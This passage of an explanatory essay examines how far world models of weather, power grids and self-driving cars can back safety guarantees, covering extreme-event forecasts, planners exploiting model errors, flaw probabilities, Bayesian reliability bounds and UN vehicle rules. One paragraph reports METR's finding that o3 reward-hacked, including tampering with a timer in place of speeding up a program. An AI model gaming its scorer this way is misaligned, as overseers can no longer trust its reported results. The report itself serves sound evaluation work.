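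The learned models mostly had smaller errors across all the weather of 2020, but the physics-based model was more accurate on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. The learned models predicted too few records and made them too mild. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The physics-based model's errors were nearly constant for cold records, and it tended to underestimate heat and wind records slightly. Zhang and colleagues attributed the difference to the physical laws in the physics-based model.

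Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) disputed this conclusion half a year later in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. The learned models in the earlier study were trained to minimise average squared error, so each forecast estimates the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the local record is 40°C. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 39°C, which is below the record even though there is a 50% chance of breaking it. A single run of a physics-based model would give 36°C or 42°C, so it would sometimes forecast a record.

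This objection is sound, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Averaging should matter least in forecasts for the next day or so, when the range of possible outcomes is narrow. But Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap in short forecasts. Some of that short-range gap may come from their choice of references, because they judged the physics-based model against ECMWF's own estimate of the weather and the original learned models against a different one.

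Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, sets of 50 or more forecasts from slightly different starting points. The share of forecasts in an ensemble that break a record is the ensemble's forecast probability of a record. They tested two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. They also tested ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, with and without a standard statistical correction fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none).

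| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Actual records per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

The result also depends on which reference the forecasts are scored against. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain about 620,000 and 800,000 heat records, but only about 320,000 appear in both. The learned ensembles clearly did better when scored against one reconstruction, but the results were mixed with the other. Wessel and colleagues then used readings from 5,778 weather stations, and the learned ensembles did better again, by a smaller margin. These tests covered only one year and one quantity, and they don't rule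 out that learned models fail in conditions further beyond their training data.

Results for tropical cyclones are also mixed. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. But both learned ensembles in that comparison underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed within 10%. The reference winds came from ECMWF's own model, which may favour ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. As Sun and colleagues point out, a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. The learned models therefore did best on the ordinary part of an extreme event. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports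 a similar pattern in paths alone. Pangu-Weather, an older learned model, forecast paths better than physics-based models overall, but not for the rare storms that turn suddenly.

The correction in the table is probably the most informative result for the inheritance argument. Without it, a leading physics-based model missed about two in five heat records with every one of its 50 forecasts. With it, the ensemble from the same model missed far fewer records entirely. The laws of physics were well tested and correct in both cases, so much of the error must have come from the rest of the model, such as the closures that determine the temperature near the ground, or from starting points that were too alike.

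These records are also mild compared with the failures that proponents of world models want to predict. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, about one temperature in 1,100 was a heat record. Many would have been ordinary elsewhere, since a record in London may be a normal summer's day in Madrid. The experiment with missing cyclones is closer to a failure nobody has seen, and the learned model did badly in it. The results on peak winds suggest that physics helps when an event is stronger than its predecessors, but they provide little evidence about how either kind of model would handle one-in-a-billion events.

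### Searching for the model's mistakes

A planner is a program that searches for the actions with the best predicted outcome. Unlike a weather forecaster, it chooses many of the conditions in which it operates. If the grid controller sends extra power along whichever line is coolest in its world model, it will tend to pick a line whose temperature the model underestimates.

The size of this effect depends on how many plans the controller compares. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's score for each has a random error that averages zero, with a standard deviation of one point. The plan with the highest score will on average look 3.2 points better than it is, or 4.9 points better if there are a million plans. This happens because the controller picks the plan that the model overrates most. If the largest errors lie outside the validated domain, a search over many plans will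 tend to choose plans there. Past records then no longer indicate how often the system will meet such conditions, as with Rowhammer.

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs, then trained a player entirely inside the imitation. The player discovered movements that kept the imitated monsters from throwing any fireballs. It survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the imitation, close to the maximum of 2,100, but for only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player moving at random. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitation more random, so that its flaws were harder to exploit, the player survived for 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game.

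Far more accurate models have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025), Erik Imgrund, Thorsten Eisenhofer and Konrad Rieck attacked GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, by searching for changes to its input that would produce false forecasts of hurricanes, heatwaves and heavy rain. They succeeded by altering less than 0.1% of the measurements, by amounts that looked like ordinary noise. A model that forecasts well from natural measurements can therefore still forecast badly when someone deliberately alters a few of them.

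Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used a similar search for a constructive purpose. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and they looked for small changes to the weather beforehand that would send it into the American East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. They found a storm that took a path like Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Emergency planners could use such a storm if the real atmosphere could produce it. The search doesn't show whether it could, because it returns whatever scores well in the model.

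AI systems also exploit errors in the programs that score them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks. In one case, o3 had to make a program faster and tampered with the timer instead. On another set of tasks, where it usually couldn't see how the scoring worked, it exploited errors in less than 1% of runs. These errors were in scoring programs rather than world models, but a controller that searches for plans that pass a check in a world model could exploit the model's errors in the same way.

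A sound overapproximation would solve this problem in principle. Every error in such a model makes it too pessimistic, so a planner gains nothing by searching for errors. But the model needs stricter validation. An average error of one degree may be good enough for a forecaster, whereas engineers whose model will be searched by a planner need a limit on the largest error in any state the planner can reach.

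### Staying inside the tested range

One way to set such a limit is to extend the rule Dalrymple and colleagues proposed for fundamental physics, so that it forbids the system from leaving the domain where the model's closures have been validated. The verifier can use the model itself to prove that the system stays in that domain, because each step starts from a state where the model is accurate.

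In the baseline controller example, an overloaded power line had to stay below 90°C, so the controller had to reduce the load before the line reached 82°C. If engineers have checked their cooling formula only up to 80°C, the controller has to reduce the load before 72°C to keep the same 8°C margin.

This precaution reduces how much current the line can carry. In the earlier example, the line could carry 1,000 amperes at 90°C when the air was at 10°C. Keeping the line below 80°C limits it to about 950. When the air is at 40°C and people are running their air conditioners, the precaution lowers the limit from about 790 amperes to about 720, or by 9%. If the remaining lines can't make up the difference, the controller has to cut off customers to stay within the range where its model is reliable.

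The edge of the domain is easy to find when only one quantity matters. With several, engineers have to decide what counts as inside. If they accept any state in which each quantity is between its lowest and highest tested values, they may accept combinations that were never tested. For example, they might have tested a component in hot air, in still air and under a heavy load, but never under all three conditions at once. With 20 quantities, there are more than a million combinations of highest and lowest values, which is too many to test.

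A stricter rule would accept only states that lie between tested ones. Zhang and colleagues found this impractical for weather, because computing the boundary around the tested states takes too long when there are many quantities. They also cite an argument from other research that new cases very probably fall outside such a boundary. A controller that followed this rule would reject almost every ordinary day.

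Engineers can also choose the wrong quantities for judging whether a condition is new to the model. In the cyclone experiment, the training data still included many storms outside the tropics with central pressures below 988 hectopascals, so the strong tropical cyclones were not new by pressure alone. But heat from condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, while storms at higher latitudes get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. Sun and colleagues could explain this because meteorologists already understood both kinds of storm. With a less familiar system, engineers might not learn which quantities matter until after a failure.

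Even a well-chosen edge is useful only if the system can stay inside it. Many Airbus airliners normally prevent their pilots from raising the nose far enough to stall, but this protection depends on sensors that can fail in unusual weather. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. Without reliable readings, the flight computers disconnected the autopilot and switched off the stall protection. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and it fell into the ocean with 228 people on board. The FAA's simulator standards prepare pilots for stalls in aircraft designed to prevent them.

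## How much confidence is left once the model itself may be wrong?

Suppose a verifier has proved that the grid controller will never cause a blackout in the world model. The people who run the real grid know that the model could be wrong, and they need a number that allows for this. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. They give a simple example in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the controller is provably safe in the model for n steps, then it is safe in reality with probability at least

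(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The reasoning is that the real controller can fail only if the model is wrong at some step, and the chance that the model is right at all n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an ε of one in a million, the bound guarantees only a 37% chance of getting through a million steps safely. The grid controller acts once a minute, so a million steps take 1.9 years. To guarantee a 99% chance of safe operation over a century, ε would have to be about one in five billion. Confirming an ε that small by comparing the model with the grid every minute would take about 30,000 years without a discrepancy.

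The bound is pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every model error as a blackout, and most errors are harmless. But it also requires ε to hold in the states the controller's search for good plans leads to, where errors may be more common than on ordinary days.

The formula also treats the risk in each minute as independent, which suits random disturbances better than mechanisms missing from the model. If the protective switches differ from their official settings today, they will probably differ tomorrow. When all the danger comes from one flaw that is either present from the start or absent, the chance of a safe run is at least the chance that the flaw is absent, however long the run. For long runs, it is therefore more useful to ask how likely the model is to contain a serious flaw.

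### Adding the chance of a flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered this question for scientific reports that give a catastrophe a tiny probability. Such a report calculates how likely the catastrophe is if the report's argument is sound. The total probability has a second term:

P(failure) = P(failure | sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | flawed) × P(flawed).

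For a world model, the argument is sound if all five premises of the inheritance argument are true and the verifier has made no mistake. Suppose the verifier calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of a blackout in the coming year, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and a grid with a flawed model has a 1% chance of a blackout that year. The possibility of a flaw adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a blackout, so the total is about 10,000 times the verifier's figure. A better proof that lowered the verifier's figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

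The total averages two very different situations. The grid is almost perfectly safe if the model has no flaw, but if it has one, the risk of a blackout is 1% every year, which adds up to a 63% chance of at least one in a century. Twenty countries that used the same model would all share any flaw in it.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The background theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may be inadequate, or somebody may have made a mistake in the calculations. The argument is sound with probability

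P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculations),

if calculation errors are independent of the other two. Well-tested physics makes the first factor very close to 1, and a machine-checked proof does much the same for the third. Suppose the chance of error is one in a million for the theory, one in 100,000 for the calculations and one in 100 for the model. The overall chance of a flaw is then still about one in 100. Ord and colleagues class the Castle Bravo explosion as a failure of this middle kind, since its designers understood the theory.

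### Where could the numbers come from?

One source of evidence is how often published work turns out to be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a study of a large database of biomedical papers, of which journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower limit on the rate of serious errors, because many never lead to a retraction.

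Ord and colleagues also considered how often arithmetic goes wrong. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though they know that a patient's life may depend on it. People who calculate risks have more time to check their work, so Ord and colleagues suggest an error rate of 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation. A long argument can go wrong at many points. One safety analysis for a particle collider in New York used about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of a certain disaster was below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one.

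The collider's safety case did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind for billions of years, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. Because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, the formula has a separate probability of failure given a flaw. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what that probability should be.

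For a world model of a national grid, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw seems optimistic. Retractions and dosing errors are distant comparisons, and the engineering cases described earlier, from reactor studies to verified software, suggest a much higher figure. If the chance of a flaw were 1 in 10, and the chance of failure given a flaw were still 1%, the chance of a blackout would be 1 in 1,000 a year. That is a million times the verifier's figure, though many grid operators might accept it.

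A critic could object that these numbers are arbitrary, but accepting the verifier's one in a billion as it stands also means assuming something about flaws. If a flawed model leads to a blackout 1% of the time, the chance of a flaw would have to be well below one in ten million for the second term not to matter. That figure would be hard to defend for any model of a large physical system. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues more generally that risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice.

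Ord and colleagues considered the chance that their own argument is wrong. In their example, the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw are both 1 in 1,000, which raises the estimated risk from a reported one in a billion to about one in a million. A reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that this approach is mistaken should still estimate the risk at about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

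Doubt could also lower the estimated risk, but a reported figure that is already close to zero can't fall much further. The objection is still partly right, because the formula gives good reason to think the verifier's number is far too low but can't establish that the right number is one in 100,000. That figure depends on a guessed 1%, and no regulator could certify a grid on that basis.

### A second argument

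Engineers can reduce the chance that a flaw undermines their conclusion by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study of whether the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could make a dangerous black hole. The study gives three arguments, and each later one covers the case where the earlier ones fail. The first is that any such black hole would evaporate. The second is that if one didn't evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have trapped the black holes made by natural collisions and come to no harm. The third is that a black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

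The equivalent for a grid would be two world models from separate teams. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw and the flaws were independent, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million. But the teams would probably have learned from the same textbooks and obtained the same faulty data on protective switches. If 5% of flaws are common to both, the beta-factor formula puts the chance that both are flawed at about 1 in 20,000. This is a useful 20-fold improvement over a single model, but far short of the 1,000-fold improvement that independence would bring.

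Ord and colleagues also recommend checking whether a risk estimate predicts the right number of smaller, more common accidents. For example, a grid model that estimates how often the whole country will lose power should also predict how often a single town will. This checks how well the model represents ordinary faults, but it could miss a mechanism that acts only in large disturbances.

### Letting trials replace the guess

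Engineers can also watch the system run for evidence of how often it fails if the model is flawed. An ordinary Bayesian calculation from that evidence requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when there are few failures or none, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced, requires only the prior beliefs an assessor can justify, and combines the trial record with the worst prior consistent with them.

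Suppose she will say only that the system has a probability θ of being unable to fail. Otherwise it fails with some probability x in each trial, and she makes no claim about how large x is. After n trials without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives an expected failure probability of

(1 − θ) × average of x(1 − x)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ) × average of (1 − x)ⁿ],

where the averages are over the unknown distribution of x. The denominator can't be less than θ. In the numerator, x(1 − x)ⁿ is small if x is tiny, because the system would rarely fail, and also if x is large, because the system would almost certainly have failed already. Setting the derivative to zero gives a maximum at x = 1/(n + 1), where the expression is about 1/(en), or 0.37/n. The expected failure probability is therefore at most about

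0.37 (1 − θ) / (θn).

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) derived this bound in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, using a proof by Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) that the worst prior puts all the doubt on a single value of x. At that value, the system would fail on average about once in as many trials as the engineers have run, and would have a 37% chance of passing them all.

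The table gives the number of clean trials needed for an expected failure probability of one in a billion. One trial is one minute of operation, so this target means about one failure in 1,900 years.

| Prior probability that the system cannot fail (θ) | Trials without a failure | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 370 million | 700 years |
| 0.9 | 41 million | 78 years |
| 0.99 | 3.7 million | 7 years |
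| 0.999 | 370,000 | 8 months |

An assessor who instead spread her belief evenly over all failure probabilities would need about a billion trials, or 1,900 years. (The 3/n rule gives three billion because it sets a 95% limit, which is stricter than an expected value.) Tested physics and components can therefore save a lot of testing if they justify a high θ, since each tenfold reduction in doubt cuts the trials needed by 90%.

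They can't remove the need for trials altogether. To rely on a single day's operation, an assessor would have to put the chance that the system can fail at no more than about 1 in 260,000. With no trials, the worst case is a system that always fails, so she would have to put that chance at no more than one in a billion.

In this calculation, 1 − θ corresponds to Ord and colleagues' chance of a flaw, and the trials replace the guess about what happens if there is one. If the proof allows a one-in-a-billion chance of failure even when the model is sound, the bound rises by that amount. But θ is still a judgement. By the 3/n rule, an assessor could support a θ of 0.99 with about 300 earlier models that were built in the same way, were used for long enough to expose any flaws, and turned out to have none. No such collection exists for world models of complex systems.

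### What counts as a trial?

As in a failure count, the trials must involve an unchanged controller on the real grid. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a flaw makes the controller fail in every minute of a day-long heatwave that comes on average once in fifty years. About one minute in 18,000 is then a heatwave minute, so if minutes were independent, seven years would almost certainly include some and reveal the flaw. But real heatwave minutes come together, so there is an 87% chance that seven years will include none. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the method to let the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed. Their model can allow for clustering, but engineers still need a basis for deciding how strong the clustering might be.

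A single failure also reduces θ to zero, because it proves that the system can fail. As Zhao and colleagues point out, engineers usually redesign a robot after a catastrophe, which makes the old record obsolete. Assessors of self-driving cars can't credibly assume that a fatal crash is impossible, so they start with some confidence that the car meets a stated target and allow for failures in the record.

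The record must also be detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can stop a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none. If the record includes only the fact that a failure occurred, the assessor doesn't know which kind it was. They found that even attempts to use such a record cautiously can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

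It can also be hard to tell whether the monitor failed. When it brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked, usually in a simulator that must also predict how other drivers would have reacted. Some of the evidence from real trials therefore depends on a world model.

### Extending confidence gradually

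For a system that has to run for decades, the chance of no failure over a given period is often more useful than an expected failure rate. Believing that the system may be unable to fail can raise this chance a lot. After a thousand hours without failure, Littlewood and Strigini's assessor with no strong opinion gave a system only an even chance of another thousand. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the system can't fail, and assumes the worst about the other 10%, gives it at least a 97% chance. For any later period, however long, the chance of no failure never falls below 90%. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives worst cases of this kind in general.

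Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a way to use such results with self-driving cars. The developer starts with a small deployment and claims safety only for a limited period ahead. Each period without a failure supports a claim about a longer period or a larger deployment. A grid company could similarly give its controller one region for a year before giving it two. This keeps the early risk small, but running one region would not reveal a flaw that appears only when the controller runs the whole country.

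### Possibly perfect systems

A claim that a system cannot fail can be easier to support than a claim that it fails once in a billion trials. A very simple program might contain no mistakes, and a proof is evidence that it contains none. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, apply this idea to systems with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Channel A is an ordinary complex system, which engineers assume has faults. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it is plausibly perfect.

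Engineers usually can't multiply the failure rates of two channels, because a situation that is difficult for one may be difficult for the other. But whether B is perfect doesn't change from one situation to the next. An accident requires A to fail and B to be imperfect, so its probability is at most

P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect).

If channel A fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that channel B is imperfect, the pair fails at most about once in a million demands. This holds even if an imperfect B would fail every time A does. Engineers can measure A's failure rate by ordinary testing, and they don't have to show that either channel is ultra-reliable on its own.

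But the two numbers are uncertain, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, addresses this problem. Suppose the same company built both channels, and the assessor thinks it equally likely to be competent or careless. If it is competent, A fails once in 100,000 demands and B has a 0.1% chance of being imperfect. If it is careless, A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 10% chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the average figures gives about 2.5 failures in 100,000 demands, but the correct average is about 5, because the bad figures occur together.

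A world model of a national grid is too complicated to be channel B. A switch that disconnects a line at a fixed temperature is a better candidate. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for self-driving cars, because they don't think engineers can guarantee the accuracy of a machine-learned model of the road. A simple emergency brake, with a radar sensor and a model of how the car moves, would protect only against a narrow class of accidents, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. It would sometimes brake needlessly, which might cause a rear-end collision. Well-tested physics gives its strongest support to narrow devices like these, because their simple models are less likely to leave out a mechanism.

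### Checking the simulators of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have made it a legal question whether simulators can be trusted. In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarises the global version of the rules, the evidence must come from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring the cars after release.

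UN News (2026) reports that simulation tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Manufacturers typically demonstrate credibility by running the same manoeuvre in the simulator and on a track and comparing measurements such as speed and stopping distance. Older UN rules on driver assistance (EUR-Lex) already have one annex on physical tests and another on assessing the credibility of simulators. Under a proposed amendment from June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs), manufacturers would document what each simulator is meant to cover and identify its limitations, which amounts to stating its validated domain.

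The rules exist in two forms. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that one, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect only as countries write it into their own law. The other is a draft UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, under which countries would recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent it to member countries on 30 July. It counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can't come into force before the end of January 2027.

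Regulators are also discussing whether simulation could replace physical tests in other vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they have yet to settle how many levels of credibility to define and how to handle uncertainties and safety margins. Comparing a simulator with track tests can show that it calculates an emergency stop correctly. The comparison reveals little about how often a child will run into the road or about obstacles nobody thought to simulate, so the manufacturer has to learn about both on real roads.
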